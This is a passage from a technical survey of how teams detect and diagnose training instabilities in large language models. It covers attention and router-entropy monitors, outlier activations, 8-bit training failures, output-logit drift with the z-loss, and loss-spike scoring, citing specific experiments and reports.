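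The milder faults were easier to see when Huang's team measured how the updates changed the product of the query and key weights, $W_q W_k^\top$, on which attention logits depend. At step 35,000 of the intermediate run, the effective rank of the change in the product was 25.8% below normal, compared with 16.6% for the updates to the separate weights. The loss in that run began to rise at about step 36,000. In the mildest setting the shortfalls were 9.9% and 3.5%, but Huang's team marks no upturn in loss for that run, so the lower rank could have been an early warning or a harmless difference.

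These results show that a fault can change the updates long before it affects the loss. But every percentage comes from a comparison with a healthy run with the same settings, which a team training a large model won't have. The researchers acknowledge that healthy updates can also have a low rank, so a fixed threshold wouldn't replace that comparison. A team could compare the updates with those from earlier in the same run, but would then have to distinguish a fault from normal changes during training.

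### Router entropy

Huang and colleagues also monitored the router, which, for each token, assigns a probability to each of the model's 128 experts and then chooses six. The entropy of these probabilities, calculated in the same way as attention entropy, measures how evenly they are spread. Equal probabilities give an entropy of 4.85. If one expert has a probability of 0.99 and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.10. The model still runs six experts in that case, but nearly all the output comes from one.

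Load measures such as MaxVio can miss this fault. If the router sends each token almost entirely to one expert, but different tokens go to different experts, the load can still be even. Some teams instead monitor how similar the router's weights are for different experts. This is also unreliable, because adding the same vector to the router's weights for every expert makes them more similar without changing any of the router's choices.

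Entropy responded to training settings that make routers unstable. Without a load-balancing penalty, higher learning rates made it fall earlier and further. With the penalty, it recovered in several runs after an initial drop, but stayed low at the highest learning rate. Small batches had an effect similar to that of high learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.01, entropy recovered with batches of 384 sequences but fell much lower with 96 or 24. An alarm triggered by the first drop would be false in many runs, so Huang's team treats only a sustained collapse as a warning.

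An entropy value means little without earlier values from the same model. Huang and colleagues measured average router entropies in finished open models from about 49% of the maximum in DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 94% in GPT-OSS-120B. They don't know whether DeepSeek's low value is a stable design feature or a side effect of training.

The two monitors also helped distinguish between faults. At step 15,000 of the harshest attention experiment, router entropy was within 0.6% of normal, but the effective rank of the attention change was about 13% lower. Removing the load-balancing penalty at low learning rates changed the router's entropy curve by about 16% and the attention curve by less than 2%.

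### The same alarm with different remedies

Warning signs in attention logits or entropy don't always mean that attention itself is at fault. Xie and colleagues reproduced a collapse in a small GPT-2 model using a version of FlashAttention that kept its running totals in a 16-bit format. All six runs collapsed within 1,400 steps. When they kept the totals in 32 bits, as standard kernels do, neither of two runs had collapsed by step 4,900.

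They then left the fault in place but replaced the damaged gradients with correct ones in one part of the network at a time. Correcting only the query and key gradients prevented collapse in all eight runs, across four model designs. When they corrected only the feed-forward gradients, seven of eight runs collapsed. In another experiment, attention worked normally, and the researchers introduced a fault elsewhere by rounding the gradients of either the feed-forward blocks or the attention values to four bits. All four runs still collapsed after the query weights grew out of control. Adding QK-norm prevented all four collapses.

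Xie's team also tested why some rounding errors make training collapse. Errors from the original fault caused a collapse in all five runs. When the researchers scrambled the signs of those errors but kept their size, none of the four runs collapsed. This supports the idea that consistent errors build up while random ones cancel. Scrambling the signs left the relative size of the gradient error at 0.734, so measuring that size at one step can't distinguish the errors that caused a collapse from those that didn't.

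For an alarm, they took the largest logit for each query on four fixed sequences, averaged these within each layer and used the highest layer average. The alarm went off when this value exceeded 30. That threshold isn't comparable with 1,800 or 4,000, because averaging reduces the influence of extreme logits. Whether one failing head triggers the alarm also depends on how many heads the layer has. If one head averages 1,000 and the others average 5, a layer with 12 heads scores 88, but a layer with 48 heads scores only 26.

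The alarm went off at step 600 or 650 in four runs with the original fault. Without treatment, runs with the same seeds collapsed 100 to 900 steps later. The exact threshold hardly mattered, because the logits grew so fast: in one run, the reading rose from 18 to 306 in 50 steps. Any threshold from 10 to 100 would have triggered within the same 50-step window. The researchers then applied different remedies as soon as the alarm went off:

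| Action after the alarm | Runs rescued |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 4 |
| QK-norm | 4 of 4 |
| Shrinking queries and keys to limit the logits to 30 | 4 of 4 |
| Smooth cap of 30 on the logits | 4 of 4 |
| The same cap, without its effect on gradients | 0 of 4 |
| Changing how the softmax handles near-ties, to reduce rounding bias | 0 of 4 |

The two versions of the cap gave the softmax exactly the same values, but only one also weakened the gradients flowing back from very large logits to the queries and keys. All four runs with the other version collapsed. Limiting the sharpness of attention was therefore not enough while the gradients kept pushing the queries and keys in the wrong direction.

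General remedies also failed. Cutting the learning rate tenfold when the alarm triggered didn't prevent divergence. Going back to an earlier checkpoint, reshuffling the data and resetting the optimizer failed from both checkpoints tried, though both were saved after the trouble began. K2-Horizon's rollback had worked for a spike that didn't recur, but here the fault persisted and caused another collapse.

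Switching on QK-norm when the alarm went off also worked in larger models, in other designs and with a different rounding fault. In six pairs of runs that encoded word positions differently, the alarm went off between steps 6,100 and 13,400. All six untreated runs later collapsed, but none of the treated ones did. These models were still small, with at most a few hundred million weights, and the researchers had introduced the faults deliberately.

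The alarm also went off at step 5,000 in a run with no injected fault. This was a false alarm, because an otherwise identical run without the monitor crossed the same threshold and never collapsed. It did no harm. After QK-norm switched on, the run finished with a held-out loss of 3.37, compared with 3.60 for the run without the monitor and 3.35 for one that used QK-norm from the start. A team can accept more false alarms when the response is a minor change like this one than when each alarm means stopping the run and returning to an earlier checkpoint.

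## What do activation norms and outlier features reveal?

Attention heads compute their queries and keys from the vectors in the residual stream, which can also grow. During training, a few dimensions of these vectors often become hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. This happens even in models that train normally, so a large value alone is not evidence of a fault.

### Three measures of size

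The root-mean-square norm (RMS) of a vector $x$ with $d$ entries is

$$\text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}$$

This is the vector's length divided by $\sqrt d$, so networks of different widths can be compared. The max-to-median ratio divides the largest absolute value by the median absolute value. Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme entries dominate:

$$\text{kurtosis}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2}$$

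The textbook version of this statistic subtracts the mean first. In *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025) don't subtract it, because the 8-bit arithmetic they wanted to protect doesn't either.

Suppose that all 6,144 entries of a vector are 1 or −1, and then one of them grows to 100:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 1 | 1.02 |
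| RMS | 1 | 1.62 |
| Max-to-median ratio | 1 | 100 |
| Kurtosis | 1 | 2,358 |

The mean barely moves. If every entry doubled instead, the mean and the RMS would double while the ratio and the kurtosis stayed the same, so a team needs to log at least one measure of each kind. It should log the median separately, because the ratio can rise when the median falls.

### Outlier features and the 6.7-billion threshold

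Researchers became interested in outliers because they interfere with quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits. A simple 8-bit method scales a vector so that its largest value becomes 127, then rounds every value to a whole number. If the largest value is 3, the representable values are 0.024 apart, but if an outlier raises it to 60, they are 0.47 apart and anything smaller than 0.24 becomes zero.

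*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem in finished models. It defined an outlier feature as a dimension whose values reach 6 or more in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of token positions. As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion weights, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. Simple quantization began to fail at around the same size. Rounding to 8 bits raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-weight model from 12.45 to 16.48. Keeping the outlier dimensions, only about 0.1% of the total, in 16 bits brought perplexity back to 12.45.

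The models depended heavily on these few outlier dimensions. Setting at most seven of them to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while removing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%.

The sharp onset is much less certain than the dependence. The evidence for it comes from comparing finished models, and EleutherAI trained the 6-billion-parameter model just below the jump while Meta trained the 6.7-billion-parameter model just above it. When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the outliers against perplexity instead of size, the increase was smooth.

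In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) tested how the training recipe affects quantization. They trained models with 6 billion weights and the same architecture, changing one setting at a time. Quantization reduced performance by 0.09% when weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) was 0.1, and by 1.36% when it was 0.001. In one layer they examined, the rounding error was 6.9 times as large after training in the 16-bit format fp16 as after training in bf16, another 16-bit format that covers a wider range of values.

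With the best settings, a model with 52 billion weights lost only about a quarter of a percent in performance when quantized, so size alone doesn't produce damaging outliers. Ahmadian's team also found no clear correlation between the number of outlier features and sensitivity to quantization, even after adjusting the threshold with help from Dettmers. The number of outlier features above a fixed threshold is therefore probably a poor signal to log.

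### Massive activations and attention sinks

Sun, Chen and colleagues described a more extreme kind of outlier in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). As a rule of thumb, they call an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median in its layer. According to a summary of earlier findings in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025), massive activations occur in a few fixed dimensions, often at the first token or at punctuation, and hardly vary with the text. Removing them can make a model fail, but replacing them with their average can preserve its performance, so the network apparently uses them as constants.

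A constant can help create an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so they have to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the connection between constants and sinks to normalization. Before attention, most networks divide each vector by its root mean square. Suppose one of a vector's 6,144 entries is 10,000 and the others are 1 or −1. After normalization, the large entry is 78.4 and the others are about 0.008 or −0.008. The vector is then almost the same whatever the small entries were, so its key is nearly constant too, and heads can learn queries that match it.

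If the large entry doubled to 20,000, it would still be 78.4 after normalization. Normalization limits every entry to $\sqrt d$, though learned gains can enlarge it afterwards. The K2 Team considered this limit too high for wide models. *K2-Horizon* introduces Grouped RMSNorm, which normalizes several groups of dimensions separately. In the model with 32 billion weights, using four groups lowers the limit from 71.6 to 35.8. The team credits the method with substantially better stability, but didn't use it in its largest model.

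Massive activations also affect many layers' logs at once. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that in language models they typically arise in an early layer and persist in the residual stream. Without residual connections, they still arose but mostly didn't spread. A maximum that rises in 40 layers on the same day may therefore reflect a single event in the earliest of them. The few dimensions that hold massive activations can also dominate the cosine similarity between hidden vectors, which complicates measurements of anisotropy.

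### When outliers appear in training

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tracked the max-to-median ratio on ten text sequences throughout the training of nine Pythia models. The models had no massive activations at the start. In the middle layers, the ratio then rose roughly logarithmically until the end of training, so each doubling of the step count added about the same amount. In the first few layers and the last one or two, it rose quickly, peaked within the first 60,000 of 143,000 steps and then declined.

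The final ratio was 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. An alarm set at 1,000 would have gone off in healthy large models but never in the smallest one.

A curve with five adjustable parameters fitted these histories with an average R-squared of 0.984, so it describes normal growth well. But the researchers fitted it to complete runs, which doesn't show that it can predict the second half of a run from the first. They also tried to predict the curves from a model's architecture alone, which worked well for the final level but only moderately for the timing.

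Changes to the architecture can prevent much of this growth. Hernández-Cano and colleagues normalized the output of each block instead of its input, limited the queries and keys, and replaced the usual feed-forward design. Over 100 billion tokens of training, their 1.5-billion-parameter model had about the same loss as a conventional one, but kurtosis was orders of magnitude lower in some activations. Networks can evidently predict text well without large outliers, although removing outliers breaks a network that has learned to use them.

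### Failing experts in Step 3.5 Flash

StepFun's mixture-of-experts model is the clearest case of activation norms revealing a hidden problem. The ratios for this model compare the activation norms of different experts in one layer, not the entries of one vector.

#### Experts that stop contributing

A "dead" expert usually means one the router has stopped using. In earlier work, StepFun found that an expert can also die while the router keeps sending it tokens. Its activations shrink towards zero and its weights stagnate or decay. Load statistics look normal because they count only the tokens an expert receives. Router entropy may not reveal the problem either.

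*Step 3.5 Flash* gives two main causes. One is a poor balance between the routed experts and the shared expert, which processes every token. If the shared expert's output has length 10 and the routed experts' combined output has length 0.1, the routed experts hardly affect the result, however evenly the router uses them. Small models may learn to correct the balance, but StepFun found that larger ones do so less reliably and recommends setting a scaling factor explicitly.

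The other cause is load balancing over too few tokens. A micro-batch might contain mostly code, and forcing the router to spread those tokens evenly keeps experts from specializing. StepFun therefore prefers to balance the load over the whole batch, or to adjust the router gradually based on the observed load. To catch dying experts early, it recommends tracking all experts' weight norms and the minimum-to-median ratio of their activation norms.

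#### Experts that explode

The opposite failure appeared in the deepest layers during the main training phase, with almost no sign of it in the training loss. In each affected layer, the output norm of one or two experts grew rapidly while the median stayed steady. Layer 38 remained stable, but in layer 45, the last layer, the largest norm rose far above the median.

StepFun compared training without clipping to two remedies. Weight clipping resembles QK-Clip. It finds the largest output norm that a weight matrix $W$ produces and shrinks the matrix if this exceeds a limit $\tau$:

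$$W \leftarrow W \cdot \frac{\tau}{\max_x \|Wx\|}$$

Activation clipping caps individual values inside each expert before its final projection, without altering the weights. It kept the activation norms bounded, whereas weight clipping only delayed their explosion. The loss curves of all three runs looked the same.

The comparison somewhat favours activation clipping because it acted throughout training, whereas the team applied weight clipping to a saved checkpoint. Continuous weight clipping might have done better. The experiment also can't establish a lead time, because the loss never failed in the run without clipping. Capping the extra size left the loss unchanged, which shows that most of it served no purpose.

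#### The causes StepFun gives

StepFun looked up the tokens that produced the largest activations. Many were the first token of a very common two-token sequence. Because the experts were small and numerous, an expert could specialize in a single such pair and still receive too few tokens for load balancing to prevent it. That expert could then predict the second token almost by itself.

The architecture encouraged such an expert's output to grow without limit, because growth was a simple way to make a prediction certain. The network adds up the outputs of all its layers and normalizes only the final sum. Suppose the expert's output has length 100 and the other outputs add up to a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. After normalization, the other outputs have about a tenth of the expert's influence. If the expert's output grows to length 1,000, they have about a hundredth.

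The experts' activation function, SwiGLU, made this easier. It multiplies two projections of the input, called the gate and up branches, entry by entry. In the exploding experts, both branches had their large values in the same few entries, though neither branch was unusually long. Suppose each branch has 100 entries and a length of 10. If every entry is 1, every product is also 1, and the result has length 10. If each branch instead has a single nonzero entry, in the same position, the result has length 100. Limiting the length of either branch would not address this concentration, so StepFun preferred to clip the values themselves.

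The last cause is the Muon optimizer. Normalization shrinks the gradients that reach a very large expert, and the usual Adam-type optimizers respond less to extremely small gradients. Muon's updates don't shrink with the gradient, so they kept strengthening the same few directions.

Part of this account has direct support. StepFun fed an exploding expert the vector the router uses to select tokens for it, then predicted the next token from that expert's output alone. That prediction matched both the real data and the whole network's prediction. The argument about Muon is plausible but less certain, because it rests on an analysis of the gradients rather than a comparison with another optimizer.

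StepFun also found large activations that it considered harmless. They came from punctuation and special tokens, mostly in shallower layers, and did not grow rapidly. They resemble the massive activations in the Pythia models.

### Late failures in 8-bit training

Outliers are more dangerous when training itself uses 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), which speed up arithmetic but cover a narrow range. In *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs*, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-weight model of the Llama 2 design in FP8. Training went normally at first, then diverged after about 200 billion tokens. Earlier FP8 experiments had stopped at 100 billion, too early to encounter the problem.

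Fishman's team also traced the outliers to SwiGLU. For one entry, with weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$, the function is

$$(x \cdot w_1)\,(x \cdot w_2)\,\sigma(x \cdot w_2)$$

where $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ point the same way, a tenfold larger input can produce a hundredfold larger output. The researchers proved that weight decay tends to align the two vectors when their inputs are large enough, though the proof applies to a network that has finished converging. In one channel that produced outliers, the correlation between the vectors rose steeply between 125 and 210 billion tokens.

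The divergence also depended on how the program chose its 8-bit scale. Many programs set the scale from the largest values in recent steps, to avoid passing over the data twice. If the recent maximum was 10 and a value of 100 then appears, it falls far outside the range. When Fishman and colleagues kept only the SwiGLU output in 16 bits, the divergence disappeared, which is strong evidence that rounding or overflow at that point caused it. They then developed Smooth-SwiGLU, which rescales each channel before rounding and reverses the scaling afterwards, so that training could stay in 8 bits.

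The correlation might have provided a warning tens of billions of tokens in advance, but the researchers plotted a channel they already knew was faulty. A team monitoring every channel would also need to know how often the two vectors align without causing trouble.

Several later results suggest that SwiGLU is only part of the problem. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained a model on 420 billion tokens with a different activation function that also grows quadratically. Training stayed smooth and kurtosis stayed low, so quadratic growth alone doesn't make a run diverge. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (2025) added Smooth-SwiGLU to training with 4-bit numbers, but the performance gap with 16-bit training still widened with model size. In *μnit Scaling* (2025), a standard model with 13 billion weights failed to converge properly in FP8, while a version with rescaled layers kept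 its quality.

The delay remains a practical difficulty. *Apertus* (2025) switched an open model with 8 billion weights to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. Training became 26% faster and the loss rose by only about 0.01. Training then looked stable for 300 billion tokens before the loss rose more substantially and the run was rolled back, so a trial of 100 billion tokens would not have caught the problem.

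Kurtosis may warn of divergence earlier than the loss or gradient norm. Hernández-Cano's team had one failed run that also used FP8 inside attention. In that run, the kurtosis of the queries, keys and values departed from its usual slow growth at about 3 billion tokens, the gradient norm began to spike consistently at 12 billion, and the loss clearly diverged at about 15 billion. This is only one failure, and the "usual" growth comes from other runs. The team also found that larger models tended to diverge later than smaller ones of the same design, so a small trial can't show when a large run would be safe.

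### Telling normal growth from a fault

A growing norm can come from normal feature development, harmless numerical drift or a developing fault. The growth rate is a useful first check. In the middle layers of the Pythia models, normal growth would be close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the step count. A curve that bends sharply upwards on that plot deserves a closer look, but the cause can't be determined from its shape.

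A team can test whether drift is harmless by taking the same measurement before and after normalization. The normalized vector doesn't change if every contribution to the residual stream doubles, but if only one expert grows, normalization shrinks everything else, as it did in Step 3.5 Flash. It therefore helps to log each component's share of the total length. Even harmless drift can become dangerous in a narrow number format, because values may overflow before normalization.

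Changing a massive activation in a saved checkpoint can show whether it is a working feature. If the network uses the activation as a constant, replacing it with its average should barely change held-out loss, while setting it to zero should raise the loss sharply. That rise alone doesn't prove that the feature is working properly, since removing an exploding expert would also hurt the predictions in which it specializes. Capping the activation is more informative, because if the loss stays the same on both ordinary text and the tokens that trigger the large values, the extra size is unnecessary.

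The most useful measurement depends on the mechanism of the suspected fault. In a SwiGLU block, it is the overlap between the two branches or their weight vectors. In low-precision training, a team can run the same batch through the same checkpoint in 8 and 16 bits. A widening gap between the two losses would point to a numerical problem, even if both were still falling.

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, propose a more general check. They found that a maximum activation of 20 was normal in one of their experiments and a sign of failure in another, so no single threshold worked. Instead, they take the input direction that a layer's weights amplify most, $u$, and compute its cosine similarity with each input $h$:

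$$\frac{h \cdot u}{\|h\|\,\|u\|}$$

In a healthy layer, some inputs should give positive values and others negative ones. If nearly all have the same sign, the layer is amplifying almost everything in the same direction. In a small GPT-2 model with a low-precision attention fault, the values had shifted to one side by step 6,671, and the loss exploded at around step 11,000. In a model with half a billion weights and an excessive learning rate, the shift was visible by step 76, and the loss exploded at about step 647. That model's maximum activation stayed close to the stable run's until just before the loss exploded.

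These lead times are long, and the stable runs stayed balanced around zero. But there was only one stable run for each failure, and the researchers chose which layers to examine after other measurements had located the problem. A model with 60 layers has hundreds of weight matrices, and some of them may be one-sided without being faulty. For example, an attention sink gives many heads the same nearly constant input as part of its normal function, so the calculation would need to exclude its tokens or count them separately.

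## What do output logits reveal?

A final normalization layer rescales the token's vector and multiplies its entries by learned gains, which gives a vector $h$. The output matrix, also called the language modelling head, has one row $e_i$ for each vocabulary item, and that item's output logit is the dot product $z_i = e_i \cdot h$.

### A shift that the loss can't detect

The output logits can all drift by the same amount without affecting the loss. The probability of item $i$ is $p_i = e^{z_i}/Z$, where $Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies both $e^{z_i}$ and $Z$ by $e^c$, so $p_i$ stays the same. For example, if a vocabulary has three items with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and $\ln Z$ is 2.41. Adding 100 to each logit raises $\ln Z$ to 102.41 but leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged.

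The z-loss makes this shift costly by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\lambda\,(\ln Z)^2$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ is usually $10^{-4}$. The penalty is then 0.0006 for the first set of logits and 1.05 for the second, so training pushes $\ln Z$ back towards zero.

Besides $\ln Z$, a few other statistics help track the output layer and take little compute. The largest logit adds little once the values are big, because it lies within 10.8 of $\ln Z$ for a vocabulary of 50,304 items. The mean logit is more useful. If the third logit in the example drops from 0 to −100, $\ln Z$ only falls from 2.41 to 2.31, but the mean falls from 1 to −32. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) notes that the mean logit equals $\mu \cdot h$, where $\mu$ is the average row of the output matrix. For the largest K2-Horizon model, computing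 the mean this way takes one dot product of length 6,144 per token instead of an average over 250,624 logits. The norms of the output matrix and of the final gains don't depend on the text.

Logs should include the batch maximum as well as the average, since logits can be extreme for one token and ordinary for the next. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram et al., 2026) examines the worst prediction during a spike in a small model. The text ended in "The Command", and the next token was "ery", as in "Commandery". The loss was 610, and the logits had a standard deviation of 122. With the same weights, replacing "Command" with a comma lowered the standard deviation to 6.9, about the normal level.

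### From PaLM to small models

Google researchers reported diverging output logits in 2022 while training PaLM, a large language model, and introduced the z-loss to prevent the divergence. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the problem in models small enough for controlled experiments. In a model with 2.4 million weights and a peak learning rate of 0.1, the output logits became very negative and the loss diverged towards the end of training, whereas attention logits tend to cause instability early. Without weight decay, the output-logit instability appeared at every model size tested, and the z-loss removed it. Weight decay also helped in the larger models.

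The drift comes largely from the optimizer. The gradient for each logit is $p_i$, minus 1 if item $i$ is the correct one. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first item is correct, the gradients are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to zero. A plain gradient step therefore leaves the average row of the output matrix unchanged. AdamW instead divides each gradient by its typical recent size, which is much smaller for rare items. If the three sizes are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the rescaled gradients are −0.5, 0.6 and 2.0, which add up to 2.1, so the step lowers the average.

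Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by using gradient descent with momentum for the output matrix and keeping AdamW for everything else. The logits nearly stopped growing.

### Why a harmless shift breaks training

With exact arithmetic, the shift would change neither the predictions nor the gradients that reach the rest of the network. But computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones. In bf16, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. Chen and colleagues give the example of two logits, 0 and 1, with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. If both shift down by 1,025, they become −1,025 and −1,024, and bf16 stores both as −1,024. Both probabilities are then 0.5, and no later step can recover the difference.

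To test whether rounding matters in practice, the researchers trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered optimal for that size. They varied only the precision of the output layer. They counted a run as failed if, in its second half, the loss was at least 0.01 above its best value so far for three evaluations in a row.

| Output layer | Failures at peak learning rate 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
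|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit throughout | not run | not run | not run | 0 of 5 |
| 32-bit weights, bf16 arithmetic | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| bf16 throughout | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, so an alarm based on their size alone would have been false there. A better measure is the rounding error itself. At each logging step, the researchers recomputed the logits in 32 bits from the same final vectors and took the typical difference from the bf16 values. This error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. A cheaper substitute is the ratio

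$$r = \frac{|\text{mean logit}|}{\text{standard deviation of the logits}}$$

because rounding error depends on the size of the logits and the probabilities depend on the differences between them. A mean of −1,000 with a standard deviation of 5 gives a ratio of 200, which is far more worrying than a mean of −10 with the same spread. Relative to the spread, the measured error did rise with this ratio.

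With a more accurate way of computing the loss for very confident predictions, all five runs with 32-bit weights and bf16 arithmetic finished without failing, though their logits and rounding errors kept growing and they might have failed later. Runs of 4 billion tokens ended before the severe growth began, so a short trial could easily miss this fault. The learning rates were deliberately high, and Chen and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to larger models trained normally.

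### The fault in Marin's output layer

Marin had a slower failure in its 8-billion-parameter model. The team left out the z-loss at first because training was stable. After the first long learning-rate decay ended at 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, the model responded poorly to instruction fine-tuning. The team suspected that the final rate was still too high, so it started a side run that lowered the rate to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ over about 100 billion tokens.

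The loss fell for most of that run. Marin's *898 Tootsie Soft-Raccoon* records that it then began to rise, on both training and held-out text, when the learning rate reached about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering the rate further made the rise worse. The loss rose slowly, and the model still did better after fine-tuning than before the extra decay, so the fine-tuning results did not reveal a fault.

The team tested several explanations for the rising loss. They reset the optimizer's running averages in case those had gone wrong, and removed weight decay in case it was overpowering the small gradients, but neither change helped. To test whether the learning rate was too low, they repeated the learning-rate decay over 200 billion tokens with a minimum of 3 × 10⁻⁵, just above the rate at which the loss had started to rise, and added a little instruction data. According to Marin's *916 Tootsie Hypnotic Spoonbill*,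 the loss rose at about the same point, or even slightly earlier.

Finally, Marin repeated the run with detailed logging of norms and gradients. *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill* reports that the output matrix had a very large norm and that its gradient exploded once the learning rate was low enough. The loss started rising only "quite some time after" that. A matching run with a z-loss of $10^{-4}$ had neither the exploding gradient nor the rise in loss. Marin then used the same z-loss in the model's final decay, which lowered the learning rate to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ over 1.34 trillion tokens, and the loss kept falling at the lowest rate.

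This is a rare public case in which a team located a fault from logged norms and confirmed it with an intervention. The norms also changed before the loss did. But the team turned on detailed logging only after it knew something was wrong, so the case doesn't show how often the same signal would raise false alarms in healthy runs.

The z-loss acts on the network only through the logits, so its success is good evidence that the fault involved the output layer. That doesn't explain why a low learning rate triggered the fault, and the team says only that the low rate interacted strangely with the large norms. Rounding may have contributed, because Marin did most of its arithmetic in bf16, except for the final softmax. Repeating the run with the whole output layer in 32 bits would have tested this.

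### Reading the norms together

Before making the z-loss a default, the Marin team tested it on models with 1.4 billion weights, trained from scratch on 42 billion tokens. *ZLoss vs Not 1.4B* compares runs with and without it under two combinations of learning-rate schedule and weight decay. In both, the z-loss made no discernible difference to the loss or the benchmark scores. This is consistent with the 8B result, because these much shorter runs had no problem for the z-loss to fix. The benefit may also depend on the rest of the training recipe. Chen and colleagues cite later Marin experiments that used a different optimizer, which keeps weight norms fixed, and in those, removing the z-loss made results substantially worse.

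The norms in the 1.4B comparison were more surprising. The z-loss, which is supposed to restrain the logits, made the norm of the output matrix considerably larger. It also made the gains of the final normalization layer smaller. Both affect the logits:

$$z_i = e_i \cdot (\gamma \odot \hat h)$$

where $\hat h$ is the normalized vector and $\gamma$ holds the gains. Doubling the matrix and halving the gains leaves every logit unchanged. Marin explains that weight decay usually pulls on the matrix but not on the gains, so the z-loss is the only pressure keeping the gains small. The matrix presumably grows to compensate, because the network still needs the same differences between logits.

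A team that logged only the matrix norm could therefore mistake a healthy run with a z-loss for a faulty one. Logging $\ln Z$ avoids this mistake because $\ln Z$ depends on both the matrix and the gains.

The matrix norm also mixes two kinds of growth. For a vocabulary of $V$ items,

$$\|E\|^2 = \sum_i \|e_i - \mu\|^2 + V\|\mu\|^2$$

The first term measures how much the rows differ from each other, and these differences determine the probabilities. The second measures the shift the rows share, which the softmax ignores. If each row is at distance 1 from the average, and the average row grows from length 0 to length 3, the matrix norm more than triples without changing the predictions. Logging the two terms separately shows which one is growing. But the length of the average row isn't a reliable warning sign by itself. In Stollenwerk and colleagues' experiments, it became large at high learning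 rates even in runs where a z-loss kept the mean logit under control.

Norms elsewhere in the network can also be misleading. Marin's *Experiment 950* trained three models with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens each, using different learning-rate schedules. Keeping the rate high for longer produced larger final weights, but the losses were very similar because normalization inside the network cancels much of the difference in scale. The large weights may have mattered during fine-tuning. After the same fine-tuning, the model with the largest weights averaged 0.57 on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, while the others averaged 0.88 and 1.10. Because the scores were so low and each model had only four fine-tuning runs, only the larger gap is clearly more than noise. Marin suggests that larger weights need larger updates before the model's behaviour changes. That would fit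 with the 8B model improving when the team raised the fine-tuning learning rate.

### What the z-loss does to the log

A z-loss also changes the normal range of the mean logit. If $\ln Z$ is exactly zero, the mean logit can't be higher than minus the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For 50,304 items this limit is −10.8, so a clearly negative mean is normal in such a run.

The z-loss does little to stop an unlikely token's logit from becoming very negative, because the penalty's gradient on each logit is $2\lambda\, p_i \ln Z$, which is close to zero when the token's probability $p_i$ is tiny. Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models with 16 to 221 million weights at seven learning rates and found that some runs with a z-loss still diverged at high rates. They also tried subtracting the average row from the output matrix after every step. For the largest model, the average excess over the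 best loss, across all seven rates, was 0.41 with neither method, 0.11 with the z-loss and 0.06 with the subtraction. Subtracting the average row always keeps the mean logit at zero, so a team using this method has to monitor the spread and the largest absolute logit instead of the mean.

The logged z-loss can also depend on the software. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the OLMo-2 models, compares two implementations of z-loss that gave the same penalty for the same logits but computed gradients differently, probably because of differences in precision. The z-loss curves differed starkly, while the ordinary loss and the benchmark scores were unaffected. The team nevertheless abandoned the run that used its own implementation and retrained from the point where the curves had separated.

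## Can a loss spike be seen coming?

When the loss jumps, a team can either wait for it to recover or rerun training from an earlier checkpoint. An early warning would leave time for a response that takes less compute. So far, brief spikes have come with almost no warning, while some faults that build up slowly have shown signs thousands of steps ahead.

### Scoring a spike

A jump of 0.1 may be routine in one run and alarming in another. The K2 Team therefore measures each loss against the recent fluctuation in the same run. *K2-Horizon* gives the score at step $t$ as

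$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}_t}$$

where $y_t$ is the loss and $m_t$ is the median loss over a trailing window that covers 1% of the run. $\text{MAD}_t$, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the losses in that window and their rolling medians. For normally distributed losses, multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation.

A score above 5 counts as a spike, which ends when the score has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row. In the one-step jump mentioned earlier, the loss reached 1.07, which was 0.18 above the median of 0.89. The score was about 15, so the typical fluctuation was about 0.18/15 = 0.012.

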